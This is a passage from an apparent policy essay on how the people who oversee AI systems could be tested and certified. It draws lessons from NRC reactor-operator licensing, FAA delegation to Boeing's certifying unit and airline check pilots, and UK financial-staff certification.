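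ISO/IEC's international draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), offers guidance for every type of organisation but isn't an exam syllabus. A European draft listed by iTeh Standards, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), shows that standards bodies can write competence requirements for people, though it covers a different job.

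### What a private certificate is worth

A training company can sell an "AI oversight" certificate without anyone's permission, so the name alone means little. A more serious certifier could follow ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. Such a body has to work out what tasks the job involves, what competence they require and how to examine it. It also has to stop its training business from influencing who passes, and set rules for renewing, suspending and withdrawing certificates. A national accreditation body can then check that it does all this. People who inspect welds for hidden cracks often hold such certificates.

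Accreditation would give an employer good reason to believe that the exam was fair and that the candidate didn't buy a pass, but it wouldn't show that the exam suited the employer's AI system.

Neither kind of certificate has much legal effect. Articles 14 and 26 don't mention certificates for overseers, and notified bodies issue certificates for providers' systems. A bank could show an inspector its officers' private certificates as evidence of competence, and the inspector might find them persuasive, particularly if the certifier was accredited. But the certificates create no presumption of compliance, and a bank doesn't break the law just because its officers have none.

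### Whether deployers should judge for themselves

There is a good case for leaving the judgement to deployers. A bank knows what its loan officers do, which applications are difficult and how long each review takes. It also has the logs and old cases to build a realistic test. Since a useful certificate has to be specific to a system, its version and its interface, a central examiner would need a different exam for almost every workplace, and many specialists. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments already struggle to provide the expertise needed to govern AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

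The main objection is that almost any arrangement can then pass as compliant. Langer and colleagues raised this worry about human oversight in general, and it seems especially serious for competence, which the Act neither defines nor requires anyone to measure. One bank might show its loan officers an hour-long video while another gives them a 200-case test with planted errors, and both could tell an inspector that their officers have the necessary competence.

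The second bank might even be worse off. If it learns that its officers catch only 40 percent of the errors, it has to retrain or replace them, and it now holds a document that an inspector or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use against it. The first bank has only an attendance list. A cautious lawyer might well advise a bank not to test its overseers at all.

The EU could remove this incentive without setting up a central exam. It could require every deployer to run a forced-error test, keep the scores and show them to the authority on request, so that a bank with no scores would be breaking the rules. If banks with the same system used the same test cases, the authority could also see which banks' officers scored unusually low. But the provider shouldn't choose those cases alone, because it could pick obvious errors, which would make its product look easier to supervise than it is.

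## US reactor operators, examined by the regulator

The EU lets a bank decide whether its own loan officers are competent to oversee a credit-scoring system, but anyone who operates a nuclear reactor in the United States needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power. Applicants normally have to pass a test run by an NRC examiner, though plant owners decide who may apply, write most of the exams and do nearly all of the re-testing.

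Reactor operators run the reactor as well as monitoring it, so they do more than a typical AI overseer. But part of the job is very similar. They must watch instruments, work out what has gone wrong when an alarm sounds, and respond correctly in time.

### From application to licence

The rules for licensing reactor operators are in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* reproduces as of July 2026. A trainee can't apply on her own to become an operator at the plant where she works. Her employer must ask the NRC to examine her, and must certify that she has finished its training and that it needs another operator. A physician must find her fit. She must also have made at least five significant control changes that affect the reactor's power or its chain reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator of it.

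She then takes a written exam of 75 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from reactor theory to her plant's emergency procedures. The pass mark is 80 percent, according to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*. A candidate for a senior operator's licence, which allows its holder to direct other operators, answers another 25 questions and needs at least 70 percent on those and 80 percent overall.

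The operating test has two parts. In the walk-through, an NRC examiner gives the applicant tasks to perform on the plant's systems and asks follow-up questions where necessary. In the simulator test, the applicant works in a crew of up to three while the examiners introduce malfunctions. They grade each person separately on diagnosing the problem, following procedures, operating the controls and communicating with the crew. The examiners identify some steps in advance as "critical tasks", such as isolating a ruptured steam generator.

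The simulator must respond as the real plant would, and the owner has to keep testing it and correct any discrepancies. If trainees use it for their five control changes, it must also model the plant's most recent load of fuel. The equivalent for an AI overseer would be a test on the current version of the system, with the screen she uses at work.

A candidate who fails must wait two months before applying again, six months after a second failure, and two years after each later one. Her employer also has to describe the extra training she has had. These rules make it hard for a candidate to keep retaking the test until she passes by luck.

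A licence covers only the plant named on it. It expires after six years, or sooner if the operator leaves her employer. To keep it active, she must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. If she falls short, she must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before resuming her duties. The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence on several grounds, including conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation.

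### Requalification

After an operator gets her first licence, her employer takes over most of the testing. The employer develops a requalification programme that lasts no more than two years and includes a comprehensive written exam, and she must pass an operating test every year. The NRC approves the programme, can ask for copies of the tests, and can give its own test instead.

Under Part 55's standard programme, operators practise responding to losses of reactor coolant and electrical power every year, mostly on simulators. They need this practice because an operator could go a whole career without a serious accident. People who oversee AI systems that rarely fail also get little experience of failures, so a yearly session of realistic failures would be sensible for them too.

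NRC inspectors visit each plant's requalification programme about once every two years. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program* (2017) reports that they spent an average of 94 hours per plant inspected in fiscal 2016. That is a little over two weeks of work for one person, so the inspectors can't re-examine everyone. They made nine findings that year about the simulators' accuracy, the quality and security of the requalification exams, and inadequate plant procedures.

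The work therefore divides roughly as follows:

| Stage | Plant owner | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Trains candidates and certifies that they are ready | Decides whether they qualify |
| Written exam | Usually drafts, supervises and grades it | Sets the standard, approves the exam and reviews the grading |
| Walk-through and simulator test | Usually drafts them | Approves, runs and grades them |
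| Requalification | Writes, runs and grades the tests | Approves the programme and inspects it |

### How plant owners came to write the exams

Until 1995, the NRC and its contractors wrote every licensing exam. The agency then expected budget cuts and thought the reactor owners' training departments had improved enough to do the drafting. In a pilot from October 1995 to April 1996, owners drafted 22 exams, which NRC examiners reviewed before use. *Requirements for Initial Operator Licensing Examinations* (Travers 1998), a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations, recommended making owner drafting a permanent option. The NRC had planned to make it compulsory, but an internal committee said the staff hadn't shown that it could impose the change without a formal justification.

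The NRC needed about two thirds of a staff member's year to write, give and document an exam, but only one third when the owner wrote the draft. The agency's annual spending on contractors for exams and requalification inspections fell from about $3 million before the pilot to $0.5 million in fiscal 1997.

Owners also know their plants better than an examiner from a regional office. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) describes a question about what a temperature sensor would show in the control room if its circuit broke. The question came from the NRC's own question bank and assumed a simple circuit, but the plant's sensors had a more complex one and behaved differently. Another question involved a falling pressure measure at a pump, although no control room instrument displays that measure. Generic questions about AI errors could easily go wrong in the same way.

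The drawback of having owners draft the exams is that they want their candidates to pass. Two NRC examiners warned that some training managers would write the easiest exam they could, and one manager had said as much to an examiner. In fiscal 1997, about 40 percent of the owners' drafts needed significant changes. During the pilot programme, most of the changes were to multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers were too implausible, which made the right one easier to guess.

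This doesn't prove that owners were cheating. Travers also considers unclear guidance, too little time and a lack of skill in writing tests as possible causes. An average draft by an owner needed 10 to 20 changes, about as many as drafts by the NRC's contractors often had. But practice didn't reliably help. Of 17 owners that had written more than one exam by the end of fiscal 1997, only about half maintained or improved the quality of their later ones.

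The NRC kept several safeguards. Instructors could not write questions on topics they had taught the candidates, or keep teaching the candidates after starting work on the exam. Writers had to sample topics systematically, so they couldn't just choose what the course had emphasised. An NRC supervisor had to approve every exam. Most importantly, NRC examiners would run and grade every simulator test and walk-through themselves, even if the owner had written the script.

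A reactor owner pays if it wants the NRC to write an exam. Unlike a company that hires its own auditor, however, it can't switch to a more lenient licensing body.

### What the pass rates can show about independence

In fiscal 2016, the NRC gave 43 exams to 502 applicants. Plant owners drafted about 93 percent of the exams. Around 95 percent of applicants for an operator's licence passed, as did around 94 percent of those for a senior licence. Between April 2022 and September 2023, 625 applicants took 56 exams. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends between Fiscal Years 2013 and 2022* reports 6,769 passes and 449 failures since 2007, a pass rate of about 94 percent.

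If owners were getting away with easy exams, one would expect candidates to do better on exams that owners had drafted. Travers compares the pass rates on the written exam:

| Licence and fiscal year | Owner drafted the exam | NRC drafted the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, 1996 | 93% | 98% |
| Senior operator, 1996 | 94% | 96% |
| Operator, 1997 | 89% | 96% |
| Senior operator, 1997 | 93% | 91% |

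In three of the four comparisons, candidates did worse on the owners' exams. The exception depends on whether one counts an NRC exam after which the owner withdrew its applications. The 91 percent figure excludes that exam, and including it would lower the figure to 82 percent.

So the owners' exams were probably no easier than the NRC's by the time candidates took them, but NRC examiners had revised them first, heavily in about 40 percent of cases in 1997. The figures support having a regulator review an owner's draft, but they are very weak evidence of what would happen without that review. They also don't show what happens when an owner grades its own candidates' simulator tests, because NRC examiners graded those tests no matter who wrote the exam.

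The NRC also did not assign exams to drafters at random. Owners with small training staffs had more reason to ask the NRC to write their exams, and their candidates may have been stronger or weaker than average. The newer data also include very few NRC-written exams, between two and five a year from fiscal 2013 to 2022. At about 12 applicants per exam, one extra failure would change the annual pass rate on these exams by roughly two to four percentage points.

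Requalification would be a better place to look for bias. The NRC already has the power to test operators itself. It could give its own test to a random sample of operators who had just passed their employer's, and see how many failed. This would show fairly directly whether employers were passing people they shouldn't. The same method would work for AI overseers whose employers certify them.

### High pass rates

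A 94 percent pass rate could mean that candidates are well prepared or that the test is easy. Some evidence points to good preparation. *Commendable Effort* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes a class of 20 people at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia who spent nearly two years preparing for a senior licence. Only ten reached the NRC's exams in 2011. If half of every class dropped out before the exams, a 94 percent pass rate would mean that only 47 percent of trainees got a licence at the first attempt.

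Seven of the ten candidates at Vogtle failed the written exam, and one of them also failed the operating test. These results weren't typical, and Vogtle itself may not be, but they show that the NRC is willing to fail most of a group. From fiscal 2013 to 2022, operators' average grades on the written exam were between 84 and 92 percent, not very far above the pass mark, which also suggests that the exam isn't trivial.

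Candidates can study from banks of old questions. In the 1990s, an NRC examiner proposed treating any question from a bank open to candidates as a test of memory, even if it was meant to test understanding. The agency called this a valid concern but made no change, partly because writing more new questions would burden reactor owners. A candidate who has memorised the answer to a question about a failing pump may not recognise the problem in a real plant. The simulator test, which is the part NRC examiners run, offers some protection against this.

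Pass rates alone can't settle the matter. It would be more useful to know whether operators with high scores go on to make fewer mistakes at work than those who barely passed. (People who failed would make a better comparison, but the NRC doesn't let them operate reactors.)

### A candidate who appealed

Charlissa Smith was one of six people at Vogtle who passed the operating test in 2011 but failed the written exam. The NRC can excuse candidates from retaking a part they have passed, but their employer has to support the request. The company made formal requests for the other five, but NRC staff discouraged it from making one for Smith, so she had to retake both parts in 2012. This time she passed the written exam and failed the simulator test.

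Smith asked the NRC to review her grade. The reviewers upheld the failure, but they marked her more strictly than the examiners had marked the rest of her class. They counted some of her errors under two headings, whereas the examiners had counted each error once. They also decided, after the exam and only in her case, that closing a particular valve had been a critical task.

She then took the case to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges within the NRC, and represented herself at a two-day hearing. The board's *Initial Decision* (2014) found that she would have passed if she had been marked as her classmates were, and ordered the staff to issue her licence, subject to remaining requirements such as health. It also found that the staff had denied her an impartial exam team. One examiner had said that her performance in the 2011 simulator test, which she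 passed, showed that she "was unsafe". Another NRC examiner, with 23 years of experience, had never met Smith but told a senior official that colleagues "went to extreme measures" to keep her from getting a licence.

The NRC is independent of plant owners and gained nothing financially from failing Smith. But its examiners had already formed an opinion of her, and the people who reviewed the decision to fail her were too ready to defend that decision. The examiner who called her unsafe may well have believed it. Even so, if a test lets unsafe people through, the regulator should raise the standard for everyone at the next exam instead of changing one person's marks on an exam already taken.

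The board could correct the result because it had detailed records, including the script for the simulator test and the scores for each skill. An AI overseer who failed a seeded-error test would need similar records to contest the result, such as the planted errors, the examiner's answer key and her own responses. Showing her these records could spoil the cases for later exams, so the examiner would need a steady supply of new ones.

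Appeals also correct only unfair failures. Nobody appeals an undeserved pass, because the candidate and her employer are happy with it and the people living near the plant never hear about it. An examiner who dreads a hearing might even pass a borderline candidate to avoid one. A certifier therefore also has to answer to somebody who cares about undeserved passes.

NRC headquarters audits a sample of exams, and in 14 exams from 2022 and 2023 it found flaws in nine of the 96 questions on basic reactor science and components. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) concluded that the agency's oversight of its exams was "effective, efficient, and reliable", although the guidance had gaps. These checks cover the quality of the tests and procedures but don't directly measure whether the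 people who passed are good operators.

The NRC learned from Smith's case. Lochbaum recounts that it set up a review team without being ordered to. The team made 23 recommendations, including clearer rules on grading, appeals and who may sit on an exam team, and the NRC adopted 22 of them.

### Plants that don't depend on their operators

The NRC doesn't require individually licensed operators at every reactor. Under Part 53, a 2026 rule written with new reactor designs in mind, a plant may use "generally licensed" operators if it needs no human action to meet its safety criteria. For example, a small reactor might shut itself down and lose its heat to the surroundings even if everyone left the control room. Under a general licence, the regulation authorises anyone who meets its conditions, so operators don't have to apply to the NRC for a personal licence.

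The principle is that the more safety depends on a person, the more scrutiny that person should get. Part 55 already sets lighter requirements for some operators. An operator at a research reactor, for example, has to work only four hours per quarter to keep her licence active. Applying the principle also keeps examiners available for the places that need them most, which matters when a single exam can take up most of a staff member's year.

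A person whom nobody relies on in an emergency can still cause one. In December 2022, licensed operators starting up a reactor withdrew its control rods too far and exceeded a limit in the plant's procedures. When deciding how closely to examine someone, a regulator should consider what that person's worst plausible mistake could do, as well as what would happen if they did nothing.

A regulator that doesn't depend on plant owners can still come under pressure from the government, which can change how much scrutiny the regulator thinks is necessary. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the NRC has proposed a broad revision of its rules on reactor licensing and oversight as part of carrying out a presidential order. The aims include removing outdated requirements and making regulation more flexible. Some of the old requirements may deserve to go.

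### Whether the principle would work for AI

A similar principle has to apply to AI, since no regulator could examine everyone who checks an AI system's output. But it is hard to work out how much depends on the overseer. Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor's fuel produces after shutdown and test how quickly that heat escapes. There is no comparable calculation for the errors of a benefits tool, which vary with the cases it receives and can change with an update.

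The Nevada referee catches 80 of the tool's 100 wrong rulings. With no later review, 80 correct rulings depend on her. If a later review catches 90 percent of the wrong rulings that leave the office, ten errors would survive without her and two with her, so only eight correct rulings depend on her. The state could then reasonably examine her less strictly. If the later review catches only 20 percent, 64 correct rulings depend on her.

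The answer therefore depends heavily on how well the other safeguards work, and often nobody has measured that. Some claimants won't ask for another review, and a second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first.

Companies also have a reason to tell different people different things about how much safety depends on the overseer. A company that wants to avoid licensing will argue that its system is safe without the overseer. When it wants permission to sell the system, it may cite the overseer as a safeguard, and after an accident it may blame her for missing the error.

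A regulator could prevent this by holding a company to its own safety argument. If the company relies on human review to show that its system is safe, the reviewer should have to pass a serious test. A company that wants lighter rules should have to show that the system meets its safety criteria without human review. It could begin by running the system on old cases without the reviewers' corrections and counting the harmful errors.

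This would work best where errors are fairly common and somebody can establish the right answer, and it would be much harder for rare disasters. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails catastrophically in fewer than one case in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 cases in a row without such a failure, all independent and similar to those the system will face in use. A major update could mean starting again. Few companies could produce that evidence, so for most AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, a regulator should assume that safety depends on the overseer.

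## Aviation employees who certify on the regulator's behalf

Owners of US nuclear plants write most licensing exams, but NRC examiners decide who passes the operating test. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, delegates more by letting company employees make official decisions in its place. Airline check pilots certify people by testing their own airline's pilots. Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) units, which are groups of manufacturers' employees, certify products by approving aircraft work for the FAA.

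Boeing's unit is still worth a close look, because investigators have studied the pressure on its members in unusual detail.

### Check pilots

Under the standard federal rules for large airlines, a captain has to pass a proficiency check every year, with either another check or a simulator course in between. The check includes emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. A pilot who fails can't fly for the airline until she passes.

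The airline chooses check pilots from its own experienced pilots and pays them. A check pilot must be qualified to captain the aircraft, train in how to run a check, and get the FAA's approval. At least every two years, an FAA inspector or a designated examiner must watch her at work. The examiner may work for the same airline.

### How Boeing's unit works

The FAA introduced ODA units in 2009, partly to ease its own workload, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's audit *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). A manufacturer applying for the authority must show that it has enough staff, facilities and experience. It must also follow an FAA-approved procedures manual.

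The manufacturer then selects employees as "unit members", who inspect aircraft, approve designs or witness tests. Boeing had more than 1,000 of them, according to the FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, which outside specialists and FAA staff completed in February 2024. A member doing delegated work is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing pays her salary.

For a design approval, Boeing's engineers write a document to show that part of the aircraft meets a rule. The FAA can review the document itself or leave it to the unit, where a member decides whether to approve it. An FAA reply form in the record of an October 2019 U.S. House hearing has a box for leaving the document to the unit, with the statement that the FAA's team "has not reviewed the document".

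An FAA team supervises the unit. Boeing also audits the unit's engineering members every year, and a member's company supervisor takes part in the audit. The expert panel saw this as a conflict of interest because the supervisor also has authority over the member's pay and career.

### What the unit approved on the 737 MAX

The FAA itself certified the design of the 737 MAX in March 2017, but it had left much of the checking to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing's unit, according to the inspector general's 2020 timeline. These plans set out how Boeing would show that the design met the rules. Until November 2019, unit members could also issue the airworthiness certificate that each new MAX needed before delivery.

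Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators identified flight control software called MCAS as a contributing cause. MCAS could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor, so one bad reading could activate it repeatedly.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing engineers asked in June 2016 whether pilots would struggle with repeated activation of MCAS, but their colleagues largely dismissed the concern or didn't deal with it properly. Boeing's later review, which is in the hearing record, found that engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. They put their reasoning in an email but not in the certification documents. Boeing also didn't redo one failure analysis that it had finished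 before redesigning MCAS. The review still found no violation of the process.

The FAA knew even less, and did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. DOT OIG concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the unit's structure didn't ensure its members were independent enough. House investigators also found several cases in which authorised Boeing employees failed to alert the FAA to safety issues, as summarised in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

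A more independent unit might not have caught the fault. A member can object only to a danger she knows about, and some of the analysis she would have relied on was out of date. But independence probably matters a lot for whether someone who knows about a danger reports it.

### Pressure inside the unit

In November 2016, while it was still seeking approval for the MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who represented the FAA. A whistleblower later gave the results to House investigators. More than 520 people took part, and 39 percent believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80 percent had encountered it more than once. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their work for the FAA and their role as Boeing's technical experts.

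Bloomberg reported that the survey covered several airliners, so the 39 percent figure isn't specific to the MAX. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, or less likely if they feared being identified. Still, 39 percent of 520 is about 200 people, which is too many to blame on a few bad managers.

Boeing's chief executive told Congress that 97 percent of the employees surveyed understood the process for reporting pressure. According to *From WSJ*, a Wall Street Journal article reposted on a pilots' forum, more than 80 percent were confident that procedures existed to deal with it. But 29 percent feared the consequences of using them.

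The FAA later alleged that between November 2017 and July 2019, employees in two Boeing units reported to managers who weren't in approved ODA positions. It also alleged that managers outside the units had pressured or interfered with members. According to the FAA, the members still did their duty. The FAA announced in 2021 that Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle this case and another about interference with an inspection.

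### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 made it illegal for supervisors at manufacturers of large aircraft to interfere with unit members and allowed the FAA to fine those supervisors personally. Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving a member duties that conflict with her work for the FAA.

Manufacturers had been able to appoint unit members themselves, but the Act required the FAA to approve each new one. It also required the FAA to provide advisers for members, allowed larger fines against companies, and created the expert panel.

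In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it created an ombudsperson to advise the unit's members. In September 2022 the FAA issued a notice on interference, which it updated a year later with new procedures.

### Which protections worked

The expert panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. It found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Some certifying employees reported that their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns.

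Some of the reorganisation had not been carried out in practice. Some engineering members had little or no contact with their new, independent supervisors and still reported to the old ones, who continued to direct their work. The written procedures that the panel reviewed also described the old structure.

Boeing also gave the panel no measurements of how well its reforms were working, though the panel had asked for them. It counted how many employees had completed its safety management training but didn't measure what they had learned, and a training record for AI overseers has the same weakness.

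Some employees told the panel that Boeing's legal department had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. The panel referred to "some" members without giving a number, so its findings show that retaliation remained possible but not how common it was.

The FAA was slow to use the new rules. In 2024 DOT OIG found that the agency hadn't made Boeing provide enough detail about allegations of pressure, and that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed their resolution. FAA managers had started a request to expand the unit's powers without knowing about investigations into continuing allegations.

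Surveys suggest a modest improvement. In a later survey commissioned by Boeing, 24.1 percent of respondents had some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. That was better than in a 2019 survey and a little below the 29 percent who feared the consequences in 2016. But the questions may have differed, and these figures don't show how much of the change was due to the Act.

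Boeing employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf continued to face pressure. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, an employee outside the certifying unit pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft didn't comply with the standards.

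The total fine also covered hundreds of quality violations and was the most the FAA could legally impose. A single 737 MAX sells for tens of millions of dollars, so a fine of this size may not outweigh the value of delivering aircraft on time.

### Authority withdrawn and returned

The FAA's stronger measure was to stop relying on the unit's signature. It took over issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX aircraft in November 2019 and for 787s in February 2022. Boeing's unit kept other powers, including design approvals, but only government inspectors, whose pay Boeing managers didn't control, could clear a finished aircraft of either type for delivery.

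The FAA hadn't decided what Boeing had to do to get the authority back. The inspector general criticised this in 2024, and the FAA agreed to set specific, measurable criteria by 30 September 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Without such criteria, a regulator could keep the authority too long, or return it because its inspectors were overstretched.

In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternating weeks. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA returned full authority for both aircraft to Boeing in July 2026. The FAA explained that Boeing's inspectors and its own had been making similar findings. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes the decision as the result of an eight-month safety review.

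Comparing the two sets of inspectors was a good idea, and much better than judging Boeing by its procedures. But it would be a weak test of how well Boeing's inspectors found rare, serious defects. Suppose each side checked 250 aircraft and one aircraft in 50 had a serious defect. Perfect FAA inspectors would find about five. If Boeing's inspectors missed half, they would find two or three, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing results, so they may have been unusually careful, and their managers may not have interfered.

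The FAA could get better evidence by re-inspecting a random sample of aircraft that the unit has already passed, without telling anyone in advance which ones. It should keep doing this now that Boeing has its authority back. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month. It had raised that limit to 47 by summer 2026, so members of the unit may face more pressure to keep up.

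### The case for delegation

The best argument for delegation is that the FAA can't do all the work itself. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the FAA didn't have enough staff to fully review the safety of new Boeing aircraft. The agency had 47 people overseeing about 1,500 Boeing delegates, or one for every 32 (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). If the FAA replaced the delegates with its own employees, it would have to recruit many of them from Boeing, since few other people know the aircraft so well.

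The FAA's own inspections also have gaps. Over three years, it completed more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, though its rules required only 54, but production problems persisted. Inspectors could choose what to audit, so some chose processes they already knew. They rarely visited unannounced or outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, although Boeing did some of the work only at other times. Boeing's own inspectors can much more easily see what happens on a night shift.

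This argument supports using company employees much more strongly than it supports letting their employer control their careers. The MAX also shows that expertise inside a company doesn't help if it never reaches the person making the decision. A regulator can't assume that the expertise will last, either. The expert panel found that Boeing's unit was losing experience as senior people left, and it heard about a similar problem at the FAA.

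Delegation also requires the FAA to support a member who refuses to approve something, because she has little reason to risk her career over an objection that the regulator may drop. FAA employees told the panel about cases in which FAA managers, without consulting the unit member or the FAA's own oversight team, had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both.

Such decisions can be hard to judge from outside, as an example in the hearing record shows. On 22 February 2019, the FAA rejected two Boeing documents on lightning protection for the 787's fuel tanks because some features were missing from a calculation of the risk of ignition. Boeing appealed, and a week later the FAA accepted its position. The agency said that its guidance could reasonably support Boeing's reading and that it had applied the guidance the same way since it first approved the 787. The FAA may have been right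 to reverse its decision, but its guidance may also have been too lenient.

### Whether check pilots have better conditions

Check pilots also work for the company whose staff they examine, but several features of the job should make it easier for them to fail someone. The FAA decides which manoeuvres a pilot must perform, and a check pilot can see whether the candidate controlled the aircraft after an engine failure. An ODA engineer, by contrast, may have to judge a long safety analysis in which the mistake is something colleagues left out.

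Failing a pilot also usually costs the company less than rejecting an aircraft. An airline can often replace a pilot who needs a few days of retraining, whereas a unit member who rejects an aircraft may delay a delivery worth tens of millions of dollars. The airline has another chance to notice an undeserved pass at the pilot's next check, particularly if a different check pilot runs it.

Union contracts at most large US airlines tie pilots' pay mainly to seniority and the aircraft they fly. This probably helps protect check pilots too, because a manager who resents a failed check has less room to retaliate through their pay. The airline could still take away the check pilot's role and the extra money that often comes with it.

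Check pilots face a different temptation, to be lenient. They may be friends with the people they test, and they know that a failure could damage a colleague's career. An airline short of pilots also has a reason to want candidates to pass. The surveys and audits of Boeing's unit can't show how often check pilots give in to either pressure. The good safety record of US airlines doesn't show this either, because a second pilot and the aircraft's automation can make up for one pilot's weaknesses.

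Check pilots may show that internal certification can work under better conditions, but this has not been proven. The FAA could test it by re-examining a random sample of pilots who had recently passed, as the NRC could with reactor operators.

Nevada could copy the check pilot system for its appeals referees. A state office outside the employment agency would approve a few senior referees as examiners, choose the seeded errors and set the pass mark. It would also watch the examiners at work and re-test some of the people they passed. The senior referees would bring the knowledge of benefits law that the office lacks. But the office would have to control the examiners' appointment and protect their pay, or the agency could punish an examiner who failed too many colleagues while the backlog was growing.

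## UK banks that certify their own staff each year

UK banks, insurers and other financial firms also certify their own employees. UK law makes a senior manager personally answerable for how the firm does this, whereas US law tries to shield Boeing's certifying employees from their managers.

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most regulated financial firms by 2021, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms behave toward customers and in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. They approve the most senior managers themselves and leave firms to certify about 139,000 other people. In October 2026, they proposed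 ending the certification part of the regime.

### What a firm has to decide

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that certified staff are people below senior manager level whose roles could seriously harm the firm or its customers. Mortgage advisers are one example. FCA rules also cover people who approve trading algorithms for use or monitor whether the algorithms comply with the firm's obligations, so some certified staff already oversee automated systems.

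According to Lewis Silkin's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the duty to certify comes from sections 63E and 63F of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and in 2025 the government proposed repealing both sections. A certificate lasts 12 months, so the firm must decide each year whether the person is still "fit and proper" for the role. The EU AI Act's duty on deployers does not require a yearly decision of this kind.

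The FCA's criteria for fitness are honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. A firm might check someone's criminal record, qualifications and unpaid debts. Only competence bears directly on whether they would notice a computer's mistakes, and firms have a lot of freedom in how they assess it. Some roles require a qualification, but there is no general exam. In April 2026, the PRA clarified that it has no set expectations for the form or procedure of the annual assessment, according to KPMG's *SM&CR reforms* (2026). Vixio's *Regulatory Impact Summary* (2026) notes that firms can include the assessment in an annual appraisal and email the certificate.

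A manager can learn a lot from an appraisal about how an employee treats customers and colleagues, but only a test will show what share of an algorithm's errors the employee catches.

### References and refusals

A firm that hires someone for a certified role must ask for references from her employers over the past six years. Those employers must disclose any finding that she wasn't fit and proper, and any disciplinary action for breaking the regulators' conduct rules. They must use a standard template and reply within four weeks, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). If a former employer later learns of serious misconduct, it may have to correct the reference.

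This makes it harder for a dishonest employee to move quietly from bank to bank. It does much less about incompetence, because an employer that never measured how many errors someone missed has nothing to disclose. References can also be unfair. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Non-Financial Misconduct Regime Will Endanger Careers* warned that rules on behaviour such as bullying, in force since September 2026, could make firms too cautious in references and hiring.

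If a firm refuses to certify someone, it must tell her in writing what it plans to do and why. She can't carry on in the role, but the firm could retrain, move or dismiss her. She can't appeal to the regulator, so she would have to use the firm's grievance procedure or employment law. An employment tribunal would mainly consider whether the firm had treated her fairly, rather than whether she was good at the job.

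### The manager who answers for it

In most firms, one senior manager is responsible for making sure the firm follows the certification rules. If the firm breaks them, the regulators can fine or ban that manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. The firm can't pay an FCA fine on the manager's behalf.

The regulators have to prove that the manager's steps were inadequate. Parliament originally passed a law requiring managers to prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the requirement before it took effect.

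### What went wrong when regulators approved staff

Before 2016, the regulators approved many of these people themselves, under the Approved Persons Regime. After the financial crisis and the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up a commission on banking standards, which concluded in 2013 that the regime gave a largely illusory impression of control. Regulators checked people when they entered a role but did too little afterwards, and many of the traders involved in the LIBOR scandal fell outside the regime.

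The regime also didn't make clear who was responsible for what. Senior bankers could say they hadn't known about a problem or that a committee had made the decision. The bank HBOS needed a rescue in 2008, but by the time the commission reported, the regulator had penalised only one of its senior executives.

The old system failed even though the regulators were independent of the banks. But those regulators mostly approved people on the basis of forms and background checks, with interviews for some senior roles, and used nothing like the NRC's simulator test. So the failure is a good argument against one-off approval and vague responsibilities, but a much weaker one against having a regulator test people.

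### How well certification has worked

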